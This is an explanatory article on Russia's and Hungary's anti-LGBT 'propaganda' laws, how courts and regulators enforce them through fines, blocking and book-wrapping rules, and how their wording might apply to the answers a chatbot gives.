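# Russia's and Hungary's "propaganda" laws and government restrictions on what AI systems say

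## The two laws and the basics of how a chatbot answers

Russia and Hungary each have a law that restricts what people may publish about homosexuality and gender transition. Russia passed its law in 2013 and greatly expanded it in 2022, and Hungary passed its law in 2021. Both governments defended their laws as protecting children. The Russian law uses the word "propaganda" for what it forbids. Critics of the Hungarian law adopted the word, and both are now often called "propaganda laws".

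The people who drafted these laws had publishers such as broadcasters, booksellers, advertisers, schools and websites in mind. A chatbot, a program that composes answers to typed questions, is none of these. Vladimir Putin signed the 2022 extension five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Can a state enforce such a rule through the answers of an AI system? And what should the developer, the company that trains the model and decides how it behaves, do if a state asks it to comply? Both questions depend on the exact words of the laws and on how a chatbot produces an answer.

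### What Russia forbids

Russia's ban on promoting homosexuality among minors began in the regions, with Ryazan in 2006, Arkhangelsk in 2011 and St Petersburg in 2012. The State Duma's *Федеральный закон N 135-ФЗ* (Federal Law 135-FZ, 2013) extended the ban nationwide. It added Article 6.21 to the Code of Administrative Offences, which covers breaches less serious than crimes.

Article 6.21 made it an offence to spread information among minors with any of three aims: to form "non-traditional sexual attitudes" in them, to make non-traditional sexual relations attractive, or to create a "distorted" idea that traditional and non-traditional relations are socially equivalent. It was also an offence to impose information about such relations that arouses interest in them. The translation in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bayev and Others v. Russia* (2017) gives the first aim as "creating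 in minors a non-traditional sexual orientation", but the Russian noun, *ustanovka*, is closer to "attitude" or "disposition". A child's attitude to other people's relationships can change without changing whom the child desires. The aim concerning social equivalence is broader still, because it need not involve sex at all. It covers saying that a gay couple's bond is worth as much as a straight couple's.

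Three activists brought the *Bayev* case after Russian courts fined them, under the earlier regional laws, for placards with messages such as "Homosexuality is normal". The Russian government told the European Court of Human Rights that lawyers understood "non-traditional sexual relations" to mean homosexual ones, and that the drafters had deliberately avoided the plainer word. It defined promotion as actively spreading information to bring others round to a set of values or a pattern of behaviour, as opposed to informing them neutrally. It treated the placards as promotion, arguing that the statement "homosexuality is natural" put psychological pressure on children. On this reading, a message could break the law by expressing approval of homosexuality, even if it was not sexually explicit.

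Russia's Constitutional Court upheld the article in September 2014 but read it narrowly. Minors could still receive information in a neutral context, meaning an educational, artistic or historical one, if it did not aim to create preferences and took account of the child's age. The court had teachers, doctors and psychologists in mind. It limited the offence to intentional acts, including those of a person "fully aware that there could be minors" in the audience. According to HSE's *Judgment of the Constitutional Court of 23 September 2014 № 24-П*, a summary from a Moscow university, the court also barred the authorities from reading the article formalistically or broadly.

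Supporters of the law would argue roughly that children cannot yet judge what adults tell them, especially about sex, and that parents have the first claim on their children's moral education. They would add that a society that understands marriage as the union of a man and a woman, and depends on it for the next generation, may keep strangers from teaching its children otherwise. According to the Constitutional Court, the law did not condemn gay people or forbid their relationships, and it left adults free to discuss the subject among themselves. The court conceded that nobody had proved beyond doubt that such information affects a child's later life, but held that parliament could presume a threat.

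That argument depended on the age of the audience, and a law that Putin signed on 5 December 2022 removed the age limit from Article 6.21. The new law covered the internet, media, books, films and advertising, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin signs law banning 'LGBT propaganda'* (2022) reported, and extended the ban to propaganda for gender transition. Penalties under Article 6.21 are heavier when the audience includes minors. Article 6.21.2 forbids giving minors information that merely "demonstrates" non-traditional relations or preferences, or that could prompt them to want to change gender. Parliament has since added the promotion of childlessness to Article 6.21.

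Once the ban covered adults, the official reasoning shifted from protecting vulnerable children to protecting the nation's way of life. Komkova and Toguzaeva (2025), two Russian legal scholars who support the ban, write in *Prohibition of gender transition propaganda in Russian legislation* that a November 2022 presidential decree on traditional values made the lifestyle of Russians something for the law to protect. They regard propaganda for gender transition as destructive of marriage and the family. The courts have been slower to adjust. In a study of 64 court decisions, *Judicial harassment against LGBT+ under the 'propaganda' law in Russia* (2024), the human rights groups Citizens' Watch and Sphere Foundation found judges still citing the 2014 definition, which rests on the immaturity of children, in cases about adults.

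### What Hungary forbids

Last-minute amendments added Hungary's content restrictions to a bill originally meant to raise the penalties for sexual abuse of children (Sorbán 2026, *CJEU*). Parliament adopted the amended bill on 15 June 2021 as Act LXXIX, on "taking more severe action against paedophile offenders" and protecting children.

Its central rule is section 6/A of the Child Protection Act. In the official English text, Magyar Közlöny's *Act LXXIX of 2021* (2021), the section forbids making certain content accessible to anyone under eighteen: pornography, content that depicts sexuality gratuitously, and content that "propagates or portrays" any "divergence from self-identity corresponding to sex at birth, sex change or homosexuality". The Act repeats the rule in the law on the protection of families and in the law on advertising. Other laws received versions of their own:

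- **Media.** Broadcasters must rate a programme as unsuitable for under-eighteens if it could harm minors, in particular because propagation or portrayal of these subjects is its "central element". News, political and sports programmes need no rating.
- **Education.** School activities about sexuality must not aim at "propagation". Outside speakers may address pupils on sexuality, drugs or the internet only if they appear on an official register.
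- **Online services.** A Roundtable on the protection of minors may investigate reports about a service provider and call on it to remove "the violating content". The provider has five days to comply before the matter goes to the media authority.

Section 6/A of the Child Protection Act is broader than the other provisions. Media, advertising and education law bind particular trades, whereas the Child Protection Act applies to all children and their parents, as the Hungarian rights group Háttér Society (2023) pointed out. A contributor to the legal forum Verfassungsblog (2021) concluded that section 6/A in practice stops parents from showing their own children a film with a same-sex family in it. Hungary may not have intended that result, but the section's wording does not exclude it.

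The Act's stated aims begin with granting children the right to "a self-identity corresponding to their sex at birth". Before the EU's Court of Justice, Hungary relied on the best interests of the child and on parents' right to have their children taught according to their own religious and philosophical convictions. A supporter would add that the same section restricts pornography, and that adults may read and watch what they like. The Court's *Values of the European Union* (2026) accepted that children's best interests and parents' rights can both justify limits on what minors see, but held that this law breaches EU law.

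### The wording side by side

| | Russia, Article 6.21 (since 2022) | Russia, Article 6.21.2 | Hungary, section 6/A (as adopted in 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Individuals, officials, companies | Individuals, officials, companies | Everyone, parents included |
| Audience | All ages | Under-18s | Under-18s |
| Forbidden act | Spreading information, or acting in public, with a listed aim | Spreading information that "demonstrates" the subject | Making accessible content that "propagates or portrays" the subject |
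| Neutral portrayal | Lawful on paper | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Vague key words | "non-traditional", "distorted", "attractiveness" | "demonstrates", "could prompt" | "propagates", "portrays" |

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which countries allow same-sex couples to marry. A bare list sent to an adult in Russia does not promote anything. If the user is fifteen, the same list arguably both "demonstrates" non-traditional relations under Russia's Article 6.21.2 and "portrays" homosexuality under Hungary's section 6/A. If the user then asks whether such a marriage is as good as any other, a plain yes breaches Russia's Article 6.21 whatever the user's age. To comply, a company would have to control the slant of each answer and know the user's age, which many chatbots have no reliable way to check.

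Sources disagree about how much neutral speech about same-sex relations is still legal in Russia. Antipov's guide *Что считается пропагандой ЛГБТ в России в 2026 году*, published in November 2026, advises readers that merely mentioning such relations is not automatically propaganda, and that it depends on content, direction and context. Citizens' Watch and Sphere Foundation quote a court in Crimea that likewise treated general, neutral information as lawful. They nonetheless consider neutral material online to be banned outright, since nobody who posts publicly can keep minors away. This is a campaigners' reading, but it follows from taking the two articles together, and it applies to a public chatbot as well as to a public post. Under criteria adopted in 2023 by Roskomnadzor, Russia's media and internet regulator, even "expressing positive evaluation or approval" of same-sex relations counts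 as propaganda.

A publisher also cannot tell from the key words where the limits lie. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, could not determine in 2013 whether the Russian bans covered "any information or opinion in favour of homosexuality" or something narrower. The European Court of Human Rights, which decided *Bayev* in the activists' favour, also criticised the vague terminology, according to the case-law site ECHRCaseLaw. Even Komkova and Toguzaeva, who want the ban to work, make the same complaint. They warn that officials could treat almost anything as likely to make children want to change gender, including a kindergarten show in which male teachers dress as women. They also list questions that the law leaves open, of the sort people ask chatbots. Is it propaganda to post a photograph with only the statement that the person changed gender?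 Is it propaganda to describe in public how transition works abroad, while adding that Russia prohibits it? They think the answer to such questions is probably yes under the present wording.

Hungary's Act does not define its two verbs either. The European Commission, in *Commission position* (2022), called "portrayal", "making available" and "promotion" unclear and very far-reaching, broad enough to cover journalism, documentaries and educational books. Hungary replied that the Commission had misunderstood. The Venice Commission read the text much as the European Commission did. It found that neither public morality nor the protection of minors could justify blanket prohibitions of this kind, according to *Hungary*, a Council of Europe press notice from December 2021.

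### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot runs on a model, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the function and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model predicts well which fragment of text comes next. The trained model is a set of numbers, not a collection of stored answers, so nobody can open it and find an entry on homosexuality. The developer then trains the model further on a smaller body of examples and ratings. This step, called fine-tuning, changes how the model tends to answer, including which subjects it will discuss.

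When a user types a question, the model calculates a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris", but after "Being gay is", it is spread over many continuations. The choice among them depends on the model's training, the rest of the conversation and partly on chance. Most services draw from among the likelier fragments instead of always taking the top one, so two people who ask the same question rarely get the same wording.

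A chatbot usually has other parts besides the model, and a restriction can enter through any part. A company that runs a service on another company's model is called the operator. Whoever runs the service, operator or developer, usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user does not normally see. Separate programs called filters may check the user's question or the model's answer, and can block or replace either. Some chatbots also search the web and give the model the text of the pages they fetch, so the answer depends partly on what those pages contained at that moment.

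A film or a book, by contrast, exists before anyone asks for it. An official can watch the film, a distributor can put an age label on it, and a broadcaster can move it to a later hour. A website can delete the page at a given address. Hungary's five-day procedure assumes "violating content" of this kind, which a provider can find and take down. A chatbot's answer has no title or address, and its only reader has usually read it by the time it is complete. Deleting it from that user's history doesn't change the answer the next user gets. To change answers in advance, a company has to alter the model, the system prompt, the filters or the search, and each change affects the answers to many questions, most of which the regulator has never seen.

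Some of the Russian terms fit a chatbot's answers poorly. Russian information law defines dissemination as action directed at "an indefinite circle of people", and a chatbot's answer goes to one person. A company could not safely rely on that difference, because the service is open to anyone and two of the 64 decisions that Citizens' Watch and Sphere Foundation examined concerned private correspondence. Answering a question is also hard to describe as "imposing" information, and the Constitutional Court had justified the ban partly on the grounds that the material it restricted was aggressive and insistent. But the clause on social equivalence applies even if nobody imposed anything. Intent is another poor fit, because nobody at the company decides on a particular sentence before the chatbot produces it. A regulator could reply that the company knows that teenagers use its product and that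 the subject will come up, which may be all the awareness the court required.

Hungary's wording presents fewer of these difficulties because Section 6/A does not require a particular aim or an audience of more than one person. On an ordinary reading, a chatbot that will describe a same-sex couple to any fifteen-year-old who asks has made that content accessible.

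## How Russia enforces its law: removal demands, fines and blocking

Russian courts seldom used the propaganda law when it banned only propaganda aimed at minors. They decided 12 cases in 2014, compared with 186 in 2023 and 221 in 2024, according to the Supreme Court figures in Meduza's *‘What even is propaganda?’* (2025). In 2024 they found 108 individuals, 25 officials and 18 companies guilty, and imposed 146 fines worth more than 37 million roubles (about $471,000). The counts cover Articles 6.21 and 6.21.2 and a neighbouring article on "propaganda of paedophilia". They exclude fines on platforms for failing to look for or delete material, because those offences come under other articles.

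The growth may have levelled off. Courts fined 87 people and companies in the first half of 2024 (Meduza, *Over 18 months, Russia imposed nearly $277,000 in fines*, 2025) and 63 in the first half of 2025 (Urania Institute, *Russian courts fine citizens 21 million rubles for LGBT propaganda*). The trend is hard to follow further because the Supreme Court's Judicial Department took two decades of statistics offline in April 2026 and missed its deadline for the second half of 2025 (The Moscow Times, *Russia Removes 2 Decades of Court Statistics From Public Access*, 2026). The sums are less reliable than the counts. Meduza's two articles both report 101 fines in 2023, but one gives the total as 16.2 million roubles and the other as nearly 26 million.

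### From a complaint to a court

A lawyer from the Russian LGBTQ group Vykhod told Meduza that most cases begin online because the police find offline activity harder to detect. Officials search the internet and rely on informants, according to Meduza's *Gay until proven otherwise* (2025). Citizens' Watch and Sphere Foundation counted at least seven cases between December 2022 and March 2024 that began with reports from members of parliament, a veterans' organisation or the Safe Internet League, a group that lobbies for censorship.

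If a website or platform hosts the material, Roskomnadzor can send it a removal demand, an official notice to delete or block the items named. If the items stay up, an official draws up a protocol, a written record of the alleged offence, and sends it to a court. The Tagansky District Court in Moscow has heard cases against most of the large companies. A court can fine a company separately for each protocol, and Roskomnadzor can block the whole service.

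Article 6.21 punishes the act of spreading propaganda, so the authorities don't have to demand removal first, and deleting the material quickly may not help. In 2026 a court in Saratov fined the news agency SaratovBusinessConsulting 500,000 roubles for a review of *Heated Rivalry*, a Canadian series about a secret romance between two hockey players. The agency's IT director received a separate fine of 50,000 roubles. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian court fines local news outlet for ‘LGBT propaganda’*, the agency had soon taken down the text, which an employee called a "harmless review" from an outside supplier. Courts also treat a post from before the 2022 ban as a continuing offence, so the author is liable for having left it up.

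The hearings offer defendants little protection. *Russia* (2026), by the Danish Immigration Service and DRC Danish Refugee Council, draws on interviews with 15 human rights workers, lawyers, journalists and others, and describes the hearings as a form of summary justice. The court needs neither witnesses nor defence counsel, and the standard of proof is minimal. Judges do not have to consult an expert on whether a text or image is propaganda. Katya Dikovskaya of the Sphere Foundation told Meduza that when investigators do bring in an expert, they usually choose one who writes what the prosecution wants. Still, courts do not always convict. Of the 92 reports they reviewed in the first half of 2025, 67 ended in punishment.

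In January 2022 the authorities charged Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, over a rainbow flag, a book about lesbians and an "Erotica" calendar. The court acquitted the company because experts could not show that the goods presented same-sex relations as desirable or as socially equivalent to others. A year later, after parliament had widened the law, prosecutors brought a new case over the same items, and the court fined Wildberries 1 million roubles. Novaya Gazeta Europe, which compared the two cases in 2023, found that judges had ordered only two expert examinations that year. The wider law kept the test of social equivalence, so it does not by itself explain why the same goods now failed it.

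### Three offences and their fines

Reports of "LGBT propaganda fines" often run together three offences that ask different things of a company.

| | Article 6.21 | Article 13.41 | Article 13.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company did wrong | Spread propaganda | Left up material it had to remove | Failed to monitor its own network |
| Whom it binds | Anyone | Hosting companies and website owners | Owners of social networks |
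| Removal demand comes first | No | Yes | No, on the regulator's reading |
| Recent fines per count | 2.5 million roubles (Apple), 4 million (Roblox) | 3.8 million and 7 million (Wikimedia) | 3.5 million (TikTok, Telegram) |

The basic fine for propaganda under Article 6.21 is 50,000 to 100,000 roubles for an individual, 100,000 to 200,000 for an official (including company executives) and 800,000 to 1 million for a company. A court may instead suspend the company's business for up to 90 days. Fines rise if the audience includes minors or the material appears in the media or online. The Danish report and Novaya Gazeta Europe put the maximum at 400,000 roubles for individuals and 5 million for companies, while Meduza gives 800,000 and 10 million. Meduza may have taken its figures from the article on paedophilia, which carries heavier fines.

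In September 2024 the Tagansky court fined Kinopoisk, a streaming service owned by the technology company Yandex, under both articles: 3 million roubles for LGBT propaganda and 7 million for propaganda of paedophilia. The court did not say which content was at issue, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Streaming Website Kinopoisk Fined $110K for ‘LGBT Propaganda’*. Russian media had linked an earlier fine of 800,000 roubles on the chief executive to Gaspar Noé's film *Love*, and Meduza links the 7 million fine to the same film. Neither Meduza nor The Moscow Times identifies the material behind the 3 million fine.

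Accounts of Apple's fines conflict, but the company most likely received three for propaganda and one for refusing to remove material. The Moscow Times' *Russian Court Fines Apple for Violating 'LGBT Propaganda' Law* cites the courts' press office as saying that the Tagansky court imposed three fines of 2.5 million roubles each on 19 May 2025 for breaches of the propaganda rules. JURIST's *Apple fined amid latest Russia anti-LGBTQA+ crackdown* gives a total of 10.5 million for three propaganda charges and one removal charge, which is consistent with the press office's figures if the removal fine was 3 million. Digital Policy Alert's *Tagansky District Court fined Apple for alleged dissemination of prohibited sexual content* gives a total of 7.5 million, but puts two of the three fines under Article 6.21 (propaganda) and one under Article 13.41 (failure to remove material). It probably counted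 the removal charge among the three. The public does not know what the fines were for, because the court heard the cases in closed session at Apple's request to protect confidential company information.

Under Article 13.41, which parliament added in December 2020, courts can fine hosting companies and website owners, including foreign ones, that ignore orders to block or delete illegal information (Richter, *Fines for Internet companies significantly increased*, 2021). Its main recent target is the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that runs Wikipedia. On 10 November 2026, the Tagansky court fined the foundation four times, 3.8 million roubles each (RIA Novosti, *Суд в Москве назначил штрафы за запрещенную информацию в "Википедии"*, 2026). The material included articles that the authorities had flagged as LGBT propaganda (Ziegler, *Moscow Court Fines Wikimedia Foundation 15.2 Million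 Rubles for Leaving Content*, 2026).

On 30 November the same court fined the foundation another 3.8 million and 7 million roubles for not removing instructions for making drugs, information about methods of suicide, and LGBT propaganda, according to Kommersant's *Суд оштрафовал владельца Wikipedia на 10,8 млн руб. за неудаление контента* (2026). Vek's *Суд в Москве оштрафовал Wikimedia Foundation на 10,8 млн рублей* (2026) reported that Roskomnadzor had sent removal notices first. Many governments would want the drug recipes removed, but the court's summary lists encyclopaedia articles about sexuality alongside them. Encyclopaedia articles are about as neutral in form as published text gets, so the supposed exception for neutral information seems to protect little.

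The month's fines came to 26 million roubles, a little over $300,000. In November the Prosecutor General's Office made a larger threat, warning Wikimedia that it might declare the foundation "undesirable", a label that makes an organisation's work in Russia a crime.

**Failure to monitor.** Article 13.50 requires social network owners to find forbidden material themselves. On 30 June 2026 the Tagansky court fined TikTok 3.5 million roubles for failing to monitor its network or limit access to information. The court told Interfax only that LGBT-related content had been on the platform (*TikTok fined 3.5-mln rubles for breaching Russian laws*, 2026). Another Moscow court fined the messaging service Telegram the same amount that day. According to Urania Institute's *Moscow Court Fines Telegram 3.5 Million Rubles*, Roskomnadzor had found two posts with drawings of female anime characters kissing,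 one in a channel with 815 subscribers and the other in a channel with about 6,500. It argued that Telegram should have detected and blocked them without help. Twitch, Pinterest and a company called Likeme received identical fines that day.

Of the three offences, failure to monitor comes closest to what a state would need to restrict a chatbot. Roskomnadzor cannot demand the removal of an answer the chatbot has not yet written, but it can demand that the company prevent such answers. Article 13.50 may not cover chatbots, because a chatbot is not obviously a social network, but Russian courts have already fined one chatbot company, Character.AI.

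### Blocking

In September 2025, Roskomnadzor recorded what it called a "positive assessment of non-traditional values" on Roblox, an American platform on which users build and play games. The wording was close to its own 2023 criteria for propaganda. Roskomnadzor blocked Roblox in December. It claimed that the content could harm the "spiritual and moral development of children", according to ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review of the Human Rights Situation* (2026). Roblox then told the regulator that it would comply with Russian law. According to Roskomnadzor, the company admitted weaknesses in its moderation and promised to remove "destructive and dangerous information".

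Despite the promise, a Moscow court fined Roblox 8 million roubles (about €90,700) in April 2026 on two counts of propaganda (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia fines Roblox 8 million rubles over ‘LGBT propaganda’*). The digital ministry announced that summer that Roblox was available again because it had met Russian legal requirements. In October the Moscow City Court upheld one of the fines, for 4 million roubles (Kommersant's *Мосгорсуд признал законным штраф Roblox за пропаганду запрещенной ЛГБТ* (2026)).

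A fine of €90,700 is unlikely to change how a large company runs its platform, but losing every user in Russia might. Roblox offered to comply after it was blocked and before it was fined. The propaganda law was only part of the dispute. Roskomnadzor also accused Roblox of hosting extremist content and said that adults often sexually harassed children there, a concern regulators elsewhere share. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much of what Roblox agreed to remove was about homosexuality.

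Fines are also hard to collect. Of the nearly 8 million roubles in propaganda fines that took effect in the first half of 2025, bailiffs had recovered about 875,000. A foreign company with no office or bank account in Russia may be able to ignore a fine, but it cannot easily get around a block.

Counts of blocked pages can overstate how many websites were affected. Roskomnadzor blocked 306 pages for LGBT propaganda in roughly the first six months of the wider ban, but 216 of them led to a single website called "Sex Change And Gay Sex Is Cool". Human rights defenders told Novaya Gazeta Europe that somebody had set up the site to troll the authorities.

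### Why services remove more than the law names

Companies that want to obey the law can learn very little from the Kinopoisk and Apple cases about what the defendants did wrong. Official assurances have not helped much either. Alexander Khinshtein, who co-wrote the 2022 bill, told worried publishers and streaming services that they could still depict same-sex relationships as a phenomenon if they did not present them as acceptable. But between April and June 2023 the authorities brought 33 cases over content that "displayed" such relationships, including films with same-sex couples or with men in women's clothes.

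An adults-only label used to protect content from the propaganda law. In 2021, a court fined the music channel Muz-TV for an awards show with male performers in gowns and what looked like a same-sex wedding. The authorities objected that the show was labelled "6+" instead of "18+" (The Moscow Times' *Russian Music Channel Fined for 'Gay Propaganda' at Awards Show* (2021)). The channel could presumably have avoided the fine with an "18+" label, but since December 2022 propaganda has been illegal regardless of its age label.

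Keeping a scene may cost a streaming service millions of roubles and bring its executives personal fines, while cutting it costs almost nothing, so a service has reason to cut a scene even if it is only unsure whether the scene is legal. In late December 2022 Roskomnadzor sent the streaming services a list of films and programmes that it recommended removing, including *Brokeback Mountain* and *Call Me By Your Name*, and they took the films down without waiting for a court. Igor Kochetkov, the founder of the Russian LGBT Network, told Novaya Gazeta Europe that the authorities could never prosecute everyone, and that ideological laws of this kind exist to make people censor themselves. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) identifies the law's target as any information about LGBTQ people, even a hint that they exist.

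A newer law extends this uncertainty beyond sexuality. Law 324-FZ, in force since 1 March 2026, forbids the distribution of films and other audiovisual works that "discredit" traditional Russian spiritual and moral values or promote their rejection. The law does not define those values. *Federal Law No. 324-FZ extends "traditional values" restrictions to online audiovisual content* (Bondarev, 2026) explains that it relies on the November 2022 presidential decree, which lists 17 of them, including patriotism and the strong family. Anyone may complain to the Ministry of Culture by sending a direct link to the work. An expert council then has 20 working days to review it. If the council agrees, the case goes to Roskomnadzor, and the platform has 24 hours to remove the work. When the law took effect, the ministry had not yet named the council's members.

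Russian platforms had begun cutting before the law came into force. Bondarev lists several examples:

- The channel TNT cropped scenes of drug use from *Anora*, which won the top prize at Cannes in 2024.
- The service Amediateka deleted Volodymyr Zelensky, who was an actor before he became Ukraine's president, from a Russian series.
- The services IVI and Viju cut nudity and a reference to suicide from *Burnt by the Sun*, a Russian film from 1994.

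None of these cuts concerned homosexuality. Companies that have learned to guess what officials dislike do so on other subjects too. No Russian rule requires a platform to tell a film's owners about a cut, so a director may never learn that the Russian version differs. The media group Gazprom-Media has automated some of this work, spending several hundred million roubles on Predicto, an AI system that screens material on two of its video services for content that breaks the rules. A company could use similar software to filter a chatbot's answers, whereas the complaint procedure requires a link to a finished work.

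### The extremism ruling

In November 2023 the Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT public movement" an extremist organisation. No such organisation exists, so it is unclear who belongs to it or what counts as supporting it. The ruling exposed people to much heavier penalties. Under Article 282.2 of the Criminal Code, the organiser of a banned extremist organisation faces six to ten years in prison and a participant two to six, with up to twelve for someone who uses an official position. Displaying an extremist symbol, which in practice includes the rainbow flag, is an administrative offence under Article 20.3. A court can fine an individual 1,000 to 2,000 roubles or order up to 15 days' detention, and a repeat offence can lead to up to four years in prison. According to the Danish report, a person on the state's register of extremists cannot hold a bank account or receive a salary.

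By June 2025 courts had issued 101 convictions for taking part in the supposed movement or displaying its supposed symbols, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Most were administrative. Extremism has become harder to distinguish from propaganda. Dikovskaya told Meduza that experts now submit the same analysis as before and only change the conclusion from "propaganda" to "extremism".

The change has affected book publishing most. In May 2025 investigators charged three people from the publishing industry with organising extremist activity for publishing and selling novels with LGBTQ themes. They face up to twelve years in prison. JURIST reported that Eksmo, Russia's largest publisher, sent bookshops a list of 48 titles to return or destroy. Some of the novels came out in 2021, when selling them to adults was legal.

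The courts often ignore what the person meant. In October 2026 the Russian news site Mediazona described five people whom courts had punished for posts that were never meant to support LGBTQ rights, and Meduza's *Russia’s anti-LGBT crackdown is punishing homophobes too* (2026) summarised the cases. Three of them involved a rainbow flag and the extremism ban:

- Vera Makeyeva, a pensioner who had welcomed the ban, received a fine of 1,500 roubles for old reposts of homophobic material that showed the flag.
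- Pyotr Voronin spent a day in jail for an image that put the flag and a swastika beside the presidents of Ukraine and France. He had meant to mock them.
- Father Grigory, a Polish Catholic priest, added the flag to a post attacking his archbishop for supporting LGBTQ people. A fine of 1,000 roubles cost him his residence permit after 24 years in Russia.

The other two received fines of 100,000 roubles for propaganda. One was Vladimir Sugakov, a pensioner who had set photographs of Pride events to a song whose title is prison slang for gay men. He said the video criticised the LGBTQ community, but neither the police nor the court examined this claim. The other had posted a sexual video about neo-Nazis that he described as a joke.

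Five cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that disapproval is not a defence. Voronin blamed an AI system that he believes the security service uses to read people's posts. Nothing in the account confirms this, although a program that looks only for a flag would make the same mistake. The cases suggest that a chatbot that repeated a homophobic argument, or described a rainbow flag in order to condemn it, could still produce something a Russian court would punish, so the surest way to comply is to avoid the subject.

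Since September 2025 Russian law has also penalised people who deliberately search for extremist material online. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political persecution, told the Danish researchers that month that it expected LGBTQ people to be among the first targets, though no court had yet applied the law. Read broadly, the law would cover a question typed into a chatbot that searches the web.

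### Two courts on the same ban

Russia's Constitutional Court and the European Court of Human Rights reached opposite conclusions about the original ban, which protected only minors. In 2014 the Constitutional Court treated the question as a matter of balancing the interests of all members of society, according to HSE's summary, and it let parliament presume harm to children.

In *Bayev* (2017), the European Court rejected that presumption. It found by six votes to one, with the Russian judge dissenting, that the ban violated freedom of expression and discriminated against gay people. The government had offered no convincing evidence that merely mentioning homosexuality harms children, and the activists' placards were neither sexually explicit nor aggressive. The court held that the government could not rely on public disapproval, because a minority's rights would then depend on the majority's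 approval. It also rejected the public health argument, because young people need accurate information about sex to protect themselves, and said that such laws reinforce prejudice.

The two courts disagreed mainly about whether the state must show that speech harms children before restricting it. If parliament needs only a reasonable suspicion of harm, the Russian law is defensible, at least in the narrow form that the Constitutional Court described; otherwise it fails. Requiring the state to show harm protects speech better, because almost any unpopular subject can arouse such a suspicion. Russian enforcement has in any case gone well beyond what the Constitutional Court approved, because the ban now covers adults.

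Russia refused to comply with *Bayev*. The European Court of Human Rights later considered online enforcement in *Klimova and Others v. Russia*. The security services had collected a large amount of data from a social network about one applicant's account and the online community she ran, to build a propaganda case against her. The court held that this violated her right to private life and could deter others from speaking. A chatbot company holds records at least as revealing, since people ask chatbots about matters they would not post in public. Russians can no longer count on the court for protection, because it has no jurisdiction over anything Russia did after 16 September 2022, less than three months before Putin extended the ban to adults.

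## How Hungary enforced its law: age labels, broadcast hours and wrapped books

Hungary rarely tried to remove material covered by its 2021 Act. Adults could still buy, watch and read nearly all of it, and officials concentrated on how children might come across it, controlling broadcast hours, shelf placement and packaging. The best-known Hungarian cases number about half a dozen and mostly concern books, whereas Russian courts decide hundreds of cases a year.

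### Late slots, closed packaging and approved speakers

Hungarian television uses age ratings. The Act put programmes whose central element is homosexuality or gender transition in the over-18 category, which channels may broadcast only between 10 pm and 5 am. Channels rate their own programmes. The Media Council, whose five members parliament elects, checks the ratings and can fine the largest channels up to 200 million forints. A comedy with one gay character probably keeps its early slot, while a drama about that character's marriage loses it. Much of television falls between these two cases. A channel that moves a popular film to 10 pm loses viewers and advertising money, so it has some reason to resist an over-strict reading, whereas a Russian streaming service loses almost nothing by cutting a single scene.

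The rule about wrapped books comes from a decree that Viktor Orbán's government issued in August 2021, not from the Act itself. It applies to products for children that portray homosexuality, gender transition or gratuitous sexuality. Shops must keep these products in closed packaging, apart from other goods, and may not display them in the window. Within 200 metres of a school or a church, shops may not sell material with such content at all, even to adults, which can rule out many bookshops in a town centre. The consumer protection departments of the state's regional government offices enforce the decree with fines.

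The same departments police most advertising. In 2019 they fined Coca-Cola 500,000 forints (about €1,500) over posters of same-sex couples. The rule they applied barred advertisements that could harm children's physical, mental, emotional or moral development, and did not mention homosexuality. Under the 2021 Act, officials no longer have to argue that a poster of two men kissing is harmful, because the Act treats such images as harmful.

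The state hardly needed fines to enforce the law in schools, because it employs most of the teachers and the official register already limited which outside speakers a school could invite.

### Bookshops and a museum

Líra, one of Hungary's largest bookshop chains, received both of the best-known fines. In July 2021, before the wrapping decree, the Pest County government office used the law against unfair trading to fine it 250,000 forints (about €700) over *Micsoda család!*, a picture book about children with same-sex parents. The office objected that the book was shelved among ordinary fairy tales without a warning to customers about the families in it.

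The second fine was nearly fifty times as large. In July 2023 the Budapest government office fined Líra 12 million forints over *Heartstopper*, a series of graphic novels about two teenage boys who fall in love. *Hungary has finally ditched an anti-LGBTQ+ law that's caused controversy for years* (Boland, 2026) puts the sum at about €30,000. Líra had shelved the books with its literature for young people and not wrapped them.

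The Líra chain sued, and a Budapest court annulled the fine because a missing comma left it unclear whether the decree imposed the duty that the office had enforced. The case did not settle whether a state may hide a book because two boys in it are in love.

The law also affected a museum. In autumn 2023 the Hungarian National Museum in Budapest was showing the World Press Photo exhibition, which included pictures of a community of elderly gay men in the Philippines. A far-right member of parliament complained, and the government told the museum to keep out under-18s. The director, László L. Simon, put up a notice but said his staff had no right to ask visitors for identity papers. The minister of culture dismissed Simon, who had voted for the Act two years earlier as a member of Orbán's party, Fidesz. An age limit is hard to apply without a way to check people's ages, and a chatbot company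 has the same difficulty with users it cannot see.

A few cases were enough to change how shops and libraries handled books. Boland reports that bookshops took children's and teenagers' books with LGBTQ characters off the shelves or wrapped them in plastic. *Szigorúan ellenőrzött könyvek* (2026), published in Népszava in July, described a librarian's post in a professional group shortly before that spring's election, which said the library had had to carry unwanted volumes down to the cellar. The decree is about selling, so a library that hides books in a cellar goes further than the decree requires. According to Budai's *Nyáry Krisztián* (2026), Líra's creative director, Krisztián Nyáry, thought by October that nobody was checking the wrapping rule any longer but that it still had an effect. These are anecdotes, and people in the book trade have an interest in telling them, but they fit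 what Russian publishers and streaming services did under a much harsher law.

### Whether a label is a mild measure

In January 2021 the Budapest government office ordered Labrisz, a lesbian association, to add a warning to its book of retold fairy tales, stating that the stories showed behaviour inconsistent with traditional gender roles.

There is a reasonable case for such labels. The book stays on sale at the same price, children can still read it if their parents approve, and parents who object learn beforehand what is in it. If the state must do something to satisfy those parents, a printed label seems close to the least restrictive option. Wrapping is more of a nuisance because customers can't leaf through a sealed book, but they can still choose whether to buy it.

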